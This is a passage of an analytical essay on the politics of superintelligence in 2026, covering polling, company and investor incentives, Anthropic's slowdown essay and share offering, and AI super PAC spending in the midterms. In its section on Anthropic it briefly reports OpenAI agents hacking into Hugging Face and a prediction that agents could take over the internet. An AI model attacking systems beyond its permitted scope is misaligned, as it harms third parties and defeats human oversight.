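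Security messages may appeal to Democrats as well as Republicans. The AI Policy Institute found in June 2026 that 74% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats supported keeping AI from America's adversaries. Republicans were more likely to support controls on exporting AI to adversaries, by 72% to 61%, so Democrats apparently shared the goal but were less keen on this way of achieving it. Democrats were slightly more likely to support coordinating safety standards with allies, by 55% to 49%, though chance could explain a gap of that size.

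Workers are an unusually broad audience. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 71% of white-collar workers and 73% of blue-collar workers expected AI to reduce job opportunities. A campaign about jobs can therefore use the same warning for both groups. Build American AI responded to this fear with adverts showing electricians and engineers, who can expect work building data centres, but the adverts would have offered little reassurance to an accountant worried about being replaced.

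### Who is a credible messenger?

The available polls mostly ask whom people trust to make decisions about AI, not whom they would believe. In a 2025 Bryson Gillette poll on who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, international scientific organisations came first. In August 2023, 82% of voters said they didn't trust technology executives to regulate themselves, according to Public Citizen, and Quinnipiac's 2026 poll also found widespread distrust of AI companies' leaders.

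A scientist therefore looks like a better messenger than a chief executive, but people can still believe someone they distrust when that person speaks against their own interests. People who expect an executive to praise his company's product may take notice if he calls it dangerous, but they may equally suspect him of advertising how powerful it is.

The most persuasive messenger may be someone the listener knows. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research from the 1940s onwards which found that conversations with respected people in their own communities influenced voters most. A minister or union representative might therefore persuade people who would ignore a famous computer scientist. But that research was about elections. Superintelligence is much less familiar, and a minister may know no more about it than the congregation does.

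### How campaigners try to persuade lawmakers

Campaigners often talk to lawmakers about voters rather than about superintelligence. In an April 2026 memo, Public Citizen warns that any lawmaker who sides with the industry is "on the wrong side of public opinion". The group wants a crackdown on AI and opposes federal attempts to stop states from passing their own AI laws. ControlAI has published similar polling of the British public.

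This approach can persuade even politicians who doubt that superintelligence is possible, because they may still worry about losing an election. But it works only if the polls are accurate and voters care enough about the issue to vote accordingly.

Public Citizen's memo overstates its evidence when it says that voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment". One poll in the memo found that 66% of Americans wanted development to slow down, but also that 76% felt people needed to keep up with AI's advancement. The memo also cites a Future of Life Institute finding that many adults would accept expert-level AI once it was proven safe. These people want conditions on AI, so a lawmaker who took the memo literally could support a ban that many of them would reject.

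Lawmakers can also find polls with opposite results. The memo cites a May 2025 poll in which voters trusted states over the federal government to regulate AI by more than three to one. Echelon Insights conducted it for Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for children's online safety. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's early 2026 poll found about the same ratio in reverse. Perhaps people want national rules but don't trust Congress to write them. Polls agree more on whether to stop states from acting. In a November 2025 YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, 57% of Americans opposed using a defence bill to block state AI laws and 19% supported it. Trump voters opposed it by 43% to 25%.

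A bigger weakness is that very few voters consider AI the most important issue. The memo cites a January 2024 poll in which 76% of voters preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI because its risks are so large, but the question mentioned those risks and no other issues. A senator can agree with the 76% and still spend her time on something else. Similarly, Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public doesn't consider an issue important, institutions and powerful interests influence policy more than public opinion does.

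Politicians seem to respond once voters are angry about something specific. Otterbein and Thompson report that Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, said in 2025 that his state was "all in on AI", then began calling for new guardrails in 2026. By 2 October, his campaign had spent more than half of its advertising money on adverts that mentioned data centres, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower in Marketing Brew. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, also changed course. Neither governor had to be persuaded that superintelligence was dangerous, or even possible, to want limits on data centres.

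## What do AI companies and investors gain from raising or lowering concern?

AI companies can gain from calming fears about superintelligence, because a less worried public puts less pressure on governments to regulate them. They can also gain from raising those fears, because when they warn that their product is dangerous, they also advertise how powerful it is. In 2026, several leading developers warned about the dangers of AI while competing to build more capable systems. Rival political networks funded largely by the technology industry spent over $100 million on that year's American midterms.

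### Doubt as a political tool

In 2018, Seth Baum considered whether companies might deliberately spread doubt about superintelligence. His paper, summarised in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, compares this possibility to the tobacco industry's efforts to make people doubt the link between smoking and cancer. Fossil fuel companies later used the same strategy on global warming.

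A company that follows this strategy can keep selling its product without proving that it's safe. It only has to persuade officials and the public that scientists haven't settled the question, then argue that governments should wait until scientists have.

Baum expected companies to do this only if regulation threatened their profits. The strategy works best when the question is hard to settle and some credible people already have doubts. Both are true of superintelligence. It doesn't exist, so nobody can test it, and many computer scientists were sceptical of it long before any company had a reason to fund them.

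Baum thought the strategy could work even better for superintelligence than it had for tobacco. The people who understand AI best often work for the companies that might build a superintelligence, as if tobacco agronomists had also led the research on lung cancer. Some of these companies also run the search engines and social networks where people look for information.

In 2018, Baum found only hints of such a campaign. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company had both dismissed fears of superintelligence, but companies weren't paying for adverts about it. He cited a survey of 45 projects to build human-level AI, in which only two dismissed the risks. He also warned against inferring a motive from a sceptical statement, since someone can honestly doubt the danger and also profit from saying so.

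The companies have much more to lose from regulation now. Anthropic alone took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. But several frontier developers have drawn attention to the risks, contrary to what the tobacco comparison would suggest. Anthropic told potential shareholders that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the industry might have to slow down. Even the industry's super PACs hardly tried to persuade voters that superintelligence would be safe.

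Baum suggested that companies might express concern to look responsible and so avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their green credentials. Companies might also praise their own safety measures and cast doubt on their rivals'.

### Why would a company warn people about its own product?

AI companies didn't invent the fear of superintelligence. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) points out that it came from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and that the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before Silicon Valley tycoons did. Companies could still have adopted the idea because it was useful to them.

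Critics have suggested ways AI companies might gain from raising concern. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, a post on a personal blog, calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department and says that slowing frontier development would keep competitors out. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that warnings about superintelligence serve a deliberate political purpose, and that lawmakers in America, Britain and Europe have concentrated on hypothetical future systems. A company might prefer that focus to stricter rules for the products it already sells.

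These explanations, and the simpler one that company leaders mean what they say, predict different behaviour:

| Explanation | What the company should do if it is true |
|---|---|
| Sincere belief | Take precautions that cost it money, and accept rules that bind it as well as others |
| Advertising | Emphasise how capable its models are, and avoid costly precautions |
| Burdening smaller rivals | Support rules that it can easily afford and small companies can't, and oppose exemptions for them |
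| Preparing for liability | Put broad warnings in legal documents, whatever it says elsewhere |
| Looking responsible | Make voluntary promises, and resist binding laws |

A company can have more than one of these motives, and its chief executive, lawyers and sales staff may not share the same ones.

### Anthropic's call to slow down

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that two things had convinced him. One was how fast AI had improved since the middle of the year, partly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other was the July attack in which OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He predicted that within six to twelve months, a more capable group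 of agents with the same faults could take over the internet.

That prediction could also serve as an advert for powerful AI. So could Amodei's observation in his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that in four years AI has gone from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. But the September essay also includes admissions that an advertiser would leave out. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had had similar, less serious incidents, partly because of faults in its own training, and that it understood only a tiny fraction of what happens inside its models.

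His plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed to only the first on its own. Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company, with much the same access as its own risk teams, and publish their findings without its editorial control. The second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress. The third was for democracies to negotiate with authoritarian governments, including over a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. As Infobae notes, outside evaluation doesn't itself slow Anthropic down, and the steps that would do so depend on other companies and governments.

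In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and said it wouldn't pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported. Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus for potential shareholders as confirming that it won't slow down alone. In his reading, Anthropic's main business plan is to have AI improve itself, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails.

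None of this proves that Amodei is insincere. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Two companies might both prefer that both slow down, but each is better off continuing whatever the other does, so both continue. A chief executive who fears superintelligence could therefore refuse to stop alone and still want an agreement that binds everyone. Amodei also seems to believe that humanity's survival depends on Anthropic building superintelligence before less responsible competitors, according to a New York Times article quoted in The Week's *Anthropic*.

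A joint pause might also violate American antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors (Felstead, 2026). Amodei asked the government for an exemption. If it grants one, whether Anthropic signs and keeps an agreement will be a much better test of his sincerity than the essay was.

Karpf (2026) is suspicious for another reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he says that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed a slowdown. A slowdown could help the leader by making it harder for others to catch up. But Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI between July and September, and a company that had fallen behind could also want a slowdown so it had time to catch up. Since Anthropic could have benefited whether it was ahead or behind, we can't learn much about its motives from its position in the race.

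### Who would the rules burden?

Amodei's proposals fit poorly with the theory that Anthropic wants to burden small competitors. Lawfare reports that he has repeatedly called for rules to spare smaller companies that aren't working on the most advanced AI. In June, he said the government should be able to block dangerous models (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)). That power would affect Anthropic more than a start-up, because Anthropic builds the kind of models the government might want to block.

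A narrower version of the theory is harder to reject. Anthropic's closest competitors are large companies, and it might hope to comply with safety rules more cheaply than they could. It might also prefer one national law to many state laws. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) wasn't sure that a leaked Anthropic draft of a federal AI bill would be better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

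OpenAI also asked for mandatory national safety regulation on 9 September 2026, according to Reuters. That doesn't fit the theory that companies express concern only to avoid regulation, though a single national law could suit OpenAI for the same reasons it could suit Anthropic. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was one of the largest donors to Leading the Future, the political network that wants light regulation. He may disagree with his company's position, or support national rules but want them weak.

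In July, Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios. This precaution gave competitors time to catch up, so it is hard to explain as advertising. But a company whose software had just attacked another business would have had good reasons to stop and investigate even if it weren't worried about superintelligence, and its lawyers would probably have insisted on it.

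### What did the share offerings show?

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, and 93 of its 335 pages described risks. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* compares this with SpaceX, whose risk section took up 38 of more than 250 pages. That is about 28% of Anthropic's document and at most 15% of SpaceX's. The length alone is weak evidence of how dangerous either company thinks AI is. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a sprawling list of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that Anthropic's list also covers its relationship with the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation.

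Preparing for liability explains the warnings in the prospectus better than those in the essays. American companies have to tell investors about significant risks before selling them shares. John Coffee, an expert on securities law at Columbia Law School, says that once the regulator has signed off on these disclosures, they limit Anthropic's liability for securities fraud if disaster strikes (Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*). They wouldn't give it the same protection against claims from people its product had harmed. Amodei had also been warning about AI for years before Anthropic had to write a prospectus, so those warnings need another explanation.

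The prospectus also gives little support to the advertising theory. Mowshowitz says that in it Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats the problem of making AI do what people intend as fairly routine, and tries to sound like a normal company. If predictions of catastrophe attracted investors, Anthropic should have featured them prominently in a document meant to sell shares. It apparently expected talk of growth to appeal to investors more than talk of extinction.

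The warnings could have cost Anthropic money. After Amodei's essay, there was speculation that the banks handling Anthropic's share sale might lower their target price or delay the sale. Altman said OpenAI no longer planned to sell shares in 2026 because it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". The delay may have been little sacrifice, since Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI had already indicated it probably wouldn't be ready until 2027.

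Anthropic went ahead with its initial public offering in November and raised $81 billion, the most any company has raised in one. The Week reports that almost all of Anthropic's 5,300 employees are now millionaires, and that the company will spend the money on computing power so that its AI can begin improving itself before its rivals' AI does. Amodei's warnings evidently didn't ruin the offering. They may have helped it, or investors may have paid more attention to the company's revenue.

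Sincere belief, combined with fear of losing to competitors, seems the best single explanation of Anthropic's behaviour. It accounts for why the company makes embarrassing admissions and supports rules that would bind it, but refuses to stop alone. But a company with these motives could still do almost everything it would do if it cared only about money.

### Chip makers, investors and open-model companies

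Frontier developers have mixed incentives. They want governments and customers to trust their products. According to Mint, Anthropic warned investors that an accident involving another company's AI could damage the whole industry's reputation. That risk gives even a selfish developer a reason to want safety rules for its competitors.

Chip makers' interests are simpler, and give them a strong reason to want less public concern about AI. They can sell to every company in the race, so they would gain nothing from one developer keeping its lead over another. A slowdown would hurt them if it reduced orders for computing power, and Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments alone at roughly $800 billion. Chip makers would also lose foreign customers under limits on exporting advanced chips, which are supported by Public First, the main network that campaigns for stricter rules.

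Venture investors buy stakes in young companies, many of which are too small to afford a large legal department. This gives investors a reason to oppose rules that are expensive to follow, as Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, have done. But investors' interests depend on which companies they have stakes in. Brad Gerstner's firm, Altimeter Capital, helped lead Anthropic's latest private funding round, and he defended the company after Amodei's essay.

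Open-model companies let anyone download their AI models and run them on their own computers. These companies can't easily switch off a downloaded copy, so a law requiring an off switch would be much harder for them to follow than for a company like Anthropic, which keeps its models on its own servers. Fear of losing control of AI therefore threatens their business more than Anthropic's. They also have an incentive to emphasise a different danger, that a few companies will control all the most powerful AI.

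These incentives are easier to work out than their effects. The best-documented attempts to influence American AI policy in 2026 came from individual investors and people connected to OpenAI and Anthropic, who funded much of the election spending on both sides.

### Election money

The two largest AI super PAC networks were Leading the Future and its opponent, Public First. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) lists the main donors to Leading the Future. Public First's donors include Amodei, who gave $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The totals and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

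| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Named donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), Greg and Anna Brockman ($25 million) | Dario Amodei ($1 million), other AI safety advocates |
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress elected | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | More than $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |

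Public First's total is self-reported. Sataua cites an independent tracker's lower estimate that all AI super PACs together spent $79 million on House and Senate races. Part of the gap is spending on races for other offices, such as the $2 million or more that Leading the Future spent on Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida.

Anthropic also gave money to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that none of it went towards elections. HR NEWS (2026) puts the gift at $20 million. The condition may have had less effect than it seems, because the gift can pay for the group's other work and free up more of its other donors' money for elections.

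The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, a state AI safety law, and ran in a Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in the House. He lost to Micah Lasher in June, about 39% to 35%. Leading the Future could claim a victory, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on him. Many observers thought the attacks had helped Bores by letting him run against the AI industry. Because the race was close and had other influences, nobody can say whether the networks' spending changed the result.

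The contest also hurt Leading the Future's fundraising. OpenAI employees objected so strongly to the campaign against Bores that Greg Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, NDTV Profit reports. Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and the group's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson in October that he wouldn't donate again.

Both networks then spent much less on the general election. By 26 October, Leading the Future had put $7.4 million into it and had $34 million left. Sledge calculates that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to close general election races, and reports that observers thought the networks feared the public's dislike of AI. But Public First had spent only $1.1 million on the general election by then, and its demand for stricter rules was popular, so that fear can't be the whole explanation. Leading the Future said that money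 had more effect in primaries, where it could make little-known candidates better known and influence their views on AI (UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*).

AI super PACs lost their largest bet on a competitive general election race. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by about four points in a state that Donald Trump won by 18 points in 2024. Republicans lost many races that November, so the nickname may not have made the difference.

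Public First, the "safety" network, also had a mixed record. It helped Representatives-elect Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who were behind two of the broadest state AI laws, win their races. But in Florida it spent about $857,000 supporting Scott Singer, a Republican who lost to Representative Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future.

Leading the Future's higher success rate doesn't show that its money was more effective, because it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. It may have wanted their gratitude more than their victory, since most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so 41 senators can block one. But gratitude isn't reliable. Donalds later supported state AI regulations that Leading the Future's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who was among the biggest beneficiaries of its money, called for federal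 guardrails and warned that AI "could also destroy our kids".

These sums were also small compared with other political giving by the same people and industry. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the whole election cycle, mostly to Republicans. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company but has many other interests, spent more than $445 million. Not all of this money was meant to influence AI policy. According to Stan, even Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

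### Do people trust AI company leaders?

Most Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. In a Quinnipiac University poll released on 30 September 2026, 3% of adults had a lot of trust in them, 21% had some, 29% had not so much, and 45% had none.

People can distrust the companies and still take their warnings seriously. In the same poll, 73% of people were concerned about AI threatening human survival, so at least 47% must have been both concerned and distrustful. Many of them may distrust these leaders because the leaders keep building something they call dangerous.

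The question also didn't separate honesty from competence or good intentions. Someone might believe every word of Amodei's essay and still not trust him to decide how fast AI should develop. Karpf takes roughly this view. He is willing to accept that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that the industry shouldn't be allowed to regulate itself.

### Does a motive make a claim false?

Someone's motive for making a claim is a good reason to check it, but doesn't show that it is false. Tobacco companies had a financial motive to deny that smoking caused cancer. Medical evidence showed that they were wrong, and their motive helped explain why they kept denying it.

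The effect of a motive is easier to see with numbers. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a new technology is dangerous, and that its maker would warn the public about a real danger 90% of the time. If the maker would give a false warning only 10% of the time, then hearing a warning should raise the person's estimate to:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69%

If warnings attract customers, and the maker would therefore also warn people about a safe technology 60% of the time, the same warning should raise the estimate only to 27%. If the maker would give the warning 90% of the time whether the technology is safe or dangerous, the warning provides no evidence and the estimate should stay at 20%.

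The estimate should fall below 20% only if the maker is more likely to warn about a safe technology than a dangerous one. A company might hide real dangers and publicise imaginary ones, but a critic who thinks AI companies do this needs evidence beyond the fact that they can profit from fear.

The same reasoning applies to reassurance. An investor who would lose money under strict regulation has a motive to call the danger exaggerated, just as Anthropic may have a motive to emphasise it. Superintelligence can't be both dangerous and safe, so having a motive for a claim doesn't make it false. People who consider only the motives of those they disagree with will keep their existing views.

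Evidence that doesn't depend on the speaker's honesty is more useful. Amodei's claim that AI agents could soon take over the internet rests partly on how existing agents behave when nobody has told them to attack anything. He has promised to give access to independent evaluators, who could test this on Anthropic's own models and could find that the agents are less dangerous than he claims. He has said that the company won't be able to remove findings just because they are unfavourable.

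## What do politicians, campaigners and academic critics gain?

Politicians, campaigners and academics can also gain from what they say about superintelligence, usually in votes, donations or influence. Their incentives depend on who pays them, what they lose if they are wrong, whose approval they need, and whether they benefit more from alarming people or reassuring them. As with the companies, these motives are a reason to check their claims, but don't make the claims false.

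### Trump's reasons to reassure people

Donald Trump has strong reasons to play down the danger. Technology donors gave Republican campaign committees and groups more than $600 million, according to a Financial Times article that Al Bayan carried in Arabic. His economic record also depends partly on AI investment. Weigel (2025) reports in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, warned that a "reversal" could cause a recession.

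In September 2026, Trump phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference, and said "the robots will not be taking over". He added that critics of AI were helping people who didn't want it to succeed, possibly including China, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. In November he told CBS, "If we don't have it, China's going to have it."

This argument assumes that China would carry on whatever America did. Bernie Sanders disagrees, and hoped that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. The argument also assumes that whoever builds superintelligence first will control it, but building it first would not protect the winner if nobody can control it.

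Trump softened his tone after his party lost the midterms. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that in the CBS interview, broadcast on 8 November, he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave America in "a deep second position" behind China. Eleven days later, at a summit in Shenzhen, he said people should watch the risks, but that America opposed all "globalist" regulation and any attempt to hold the technology back, according to Infostart's *Mesterséges intelligencia* (2026). He therefore seems willing to consider only fairly light, domestic rules.

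His government has been more cautious than his speeches. In October, its new Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control", according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). This suggests that officials are not sure that losing control of AI is a hoax.

If Trump is wrong, voters can punish Republicans who hope to succeed him, but not Trump directly, because he can't run for president again. That may help explain why Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, whom many expect to run in 2028, has distanced himself from Trump's support for the AI industry.

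### Sanders, Bannon and Ansari

Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, spoke one after the other at a Washington event on 15 September 2026. Both attacked AI company leaders, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). Sanders wanted Congress to ban superintelligence. Bannon, who said "We're not doomers," wanted to stop the exchange of chips, technology and knowledge with China and to remove Chinese nationals from American AI laboratories.

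They also disagreed about who should act. Shepard and Birnbaum (2026), in *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*, report that Bannon preferred action by the president because legislation would be complicated and slow. Each man favoured the branch of government where he had more influence, since Sanders is a senator and Bannon is a longtime ally of the president.

Warnings about AI suit both Sanders's and Bannon's audiences. Sanders has long relied on small donations and campaigned against billionaires, so his supporters were already receptive to an attack on technology companies. Bannon holds no office and needs an audience more than votes. Many of his followers distrust Silicon Valley and China, and his message combines both kinds of distrust.

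Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, who also wants a ban, holds a safe Democratic seat, so she needs the approval of Democratic primary voters more than that of Republicans or technology donors.

If these politicians are wrong about the danger, their mistake may be hard to see. A pause could delay a useful drug, but few voters would miss one that nobody had developed yet. If no disaster followed, supporters of the pause could credit it with preventing one. Trump could also cite every year without a disaster as proof that he was right, although a serious accident would quickly discredit him.

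### Why both parties are divided

Republicans depend on groups that want different things from AI policy. Technology donors and many China hawks want fast development, while religious conservatives, parents and workers have reasons to want limits. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies told Weigel in 2025 that Trump's AI policy was unpopular because his main adviser on it represented "Big Tech". House Speaker Mike Johnson tried to satisfy both sides. He said he supported guardrails but wanted companies to police safety, and warned that a moratorium would let China overtake America.

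Democrats find it easier to attack technology billionaires, but they have had reasons to stay quiet. In spring 2026, party strategists advised candidates not to antagonise pro-AI groups, which had more than $300 million to spend (Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists*). Alex Jacquez, a former White House adviser, said candidates saw little benefit in risking $20 million of spending in their race.

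Some Democrats also gained from the industry's money. According to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*, at one point during the primaries the three candidates who had benefited most from Leading the Future, the super PAC network that wants light regulation, were all Democrats. One was Representative Ritchie Torres of New York, who had introduced a bill aimed at "unleashing AI innovation".

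By the general election, the incentives had changed. A CNBC survey found that 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI until Congress passed relevant rules, while 32% wanted development to continue (UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*). Trump's position also let Democrats present themselves as the party of guardrails. After the election, Tomorrow Together, a group that had spent $6.5 million supporting candidates who wanted more regulation, began a $1.1 million project on how to talk to voters about AI. Co-founder Rob Flaherty said that voters hadn't known early in the campaign which party to trust on AI, but that Democrats now had the lead (Associated Press' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda*, 2026).

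That lead gives Democrats a reason to keep disagreeing with Trump. If they passed a law that he signed, he could share the credit, and the issue might help them less in 2028. The industry is also courting them. Before the election that gave Democrats their new majority, Palantir and Meta hired lobbyists with closer ties to the party. OpenAI hired Jessica Schumer, the daughter of the party's Senate leader.

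### The advice to Republicans

Some Republicans had begun to change course before the election. Common Dreams' *GOP Accused of Trying to 'Pull Wool Over the Eyes'* reports that the party's Senate campaign committee called data centres "a sleeper issue for the entire election cycle" in an internal memo. Republican candidates increasingly called for guardrails and an end to the industry's tax breaks, but not for a ban on new data centres.

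The party then lost both houses of Congress, along with statewide offices in conservative states that Democrats hadn't won in decades, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026). Activists and lobbyists offered several pieces of advice:

- Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, told the party to send its technology allies "back to Silicon Valley" and distance itself from Elon Musk, Huang and Sacks.
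- Amy Kremer, a pro-Trump activist, said Republicans had gambled on AI money and ignored their voters.
- Janet Kelly, who leads a conservative group that supports regulation, said voters expected very quick action.
- Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that the "beat China" message hadn't resonated where the party most needed it to.

Some of these advisers stood to gain from what they recommended. Steinhauser and Kelly both run groups that campaign on AI, so a defeat blamed on the industry strengthens their case. Joynes co-leads the technology practice of a lobbying firm, and her clients may pay for advice on adapting to the new politics.

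The advice may also exaggerate how many votes a new AI policy would win. The Cato Institute cites a Gallup poll in which voters ranked AI and data centres tenth out of eleven issues, ahead only of climate change. Republicans could regulate AI and still lose if voters remained unhappy about the economy.

The risk to Republicans' funding is clearer, but even that might not be a good reason to protect the industry. Laura Loomer, a far-right influencer, predicted that the technology giants would return to supporting the left. If she is right, Republicans could lose the money even if they protect the industry.

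### Campaigners who warn about superintelligence

Nonprofit campaigners depend on donors rather than on selling AI. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars. He has also given money to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). ControlAI, the AI Policy Institute and PauseAI, which organises protests for an international pause, rely on donations too.

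Donors to these groups often give because they think advanced AI is dangerous, so a group that publicly concluded it was safe would probably lose many of them. This can affect a group's message even if its staff are honest, because people who already fear superintelligence are the most likely to apply for the jobs.

These groups also need attention, which can bring them access to lawmakers. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, used to struggle to get lawmakers to listen. Mowshowitz reports in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that after Jacob Coxon's resignation, about six representatives came to a meeting Soares had planned with one, and they asked questions such as how much time was left. Representative Greg Casar, who sponsored the ban with Sanders, already feared extinction after reading the book Soares co-wrote. The Future of Life Institute organised the event where Sanders and Bannon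 spoke, and invited actors, religious leaders and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots.

A false alarm could damage a campaign group's reputation, but a prediction without a date is hard to disprove. If nobody builds superintelligence for thirty years, MIRI can still say that the danger lies ahead. A group that predicted a catastrophe by 2028 would risk its credibility much more.

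Leading the Future and campaigners for stricter rules spent similar amounts in the midterms. But technology donors gave Republican groups many times more than either side's total.

Mowshowitz, who sympathises with the campaigners, rejects the charge that warnings about extinction are marketing. He says AI companies discourage current employees from discussing the danger, and that the most worried often resign so they can speak. For example, Robert O'Callahan left Google because his team was designing chips to speed up AI, which he thought was already progressing too fast. His argument is a good answer to that charge against companies, but it doesn't address nonprofits' incentives. Nonprofit staff could reply that many of them would earn more at an AI company, though influence can also be a reward.

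### When campaigners commission the polls

A campaign group can pay for polls both to learn what people think and to persuade lawmakers that the public agrees with it. The second aim gives it a reason to publish favourable results and leave out others.

ControlAI published YouGov's polling on limits to superintelligence and also helped to write bills that would impose them. It wrote a British bill and consulted on the American one, according to a TIME report quoted in Sayer Ji's *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London* (2026). A lawmaker might therefore receive both a proposed ban and the evidence of its popularity from the same organisation.

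Ji is hostile to ControlAI and had to correct his claim that it had drafted the American bill too. Companies and campaign groups often help lawmakers write bills, so ControlAI's involvement doesn't make either proposal a bad one, but it does mean lawmakers should look for polls by people who don't campaign on the issue.

The AI Policy Institute has a similar conflict of interest because its sister organisation lobbies. Campaigners' published results look much like other pollsters', but nobody can compare answers to questions the campaigners never published. It would help to publish every question before the interviews begin, or to let an opponent write half of them. Releasing detailed results, as the AI Policy Institute did in 2026, would also help.

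A polling firm wants its client to return, but it also wants other clients to trust its results. So it has a reason to report the numbers accurately, even if it lets the client choose questions that favor the client's view.

### Campaigners against strict rules

Leading the Future's donors could lose money if regulation delayed new models. The network opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). It needs to satisfy those donors and win over lawmakers, but it doesn't need the public to like AI, because its candidates can win by talking about other subjects.

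A group that opposes strict rules can reassure the public about superintelligence, but it can also raise alarm about China or about fifty states passing conflicting laws. These warnings make regulation seem dangerous without requiring anyone to prove that superintelligence is safe.

Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a group formed to oppose Leading the Future, accused industry leaders of paying "lip service to regulation" while funding its opponents. Leading the Future's spokesperson replied that it wanted "a strong, responsible national regulatory AI framework". Greg Brockman, the OpenAI president who helps fund the network, had written in 2025 that being pro-AI didn't mean opposing regulation. Their support for a particular federal bill would be better evidence of what they want than these statements. If the bill blocked state laws and put few binding duties in their place, it would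 mainly benefit the companies.

Donors may also stop giving to a campaign that loses. Hashim and Irwin report that Leading the Future received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, so it has a reason to present its results favourably.

Opposition to regulation can also come from principle. The libertarian Cato Institute opposes a national ban on data centres but says local communities should be free to reject them. A group that only wanted to help the industry would have little reason to defend that freedom.

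Groups that criticise political spending also benefit from attention to it. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to political groups linked to the industry. The total includes Anthropic's money, so it covers more than spending against regulation.

### Academic critics

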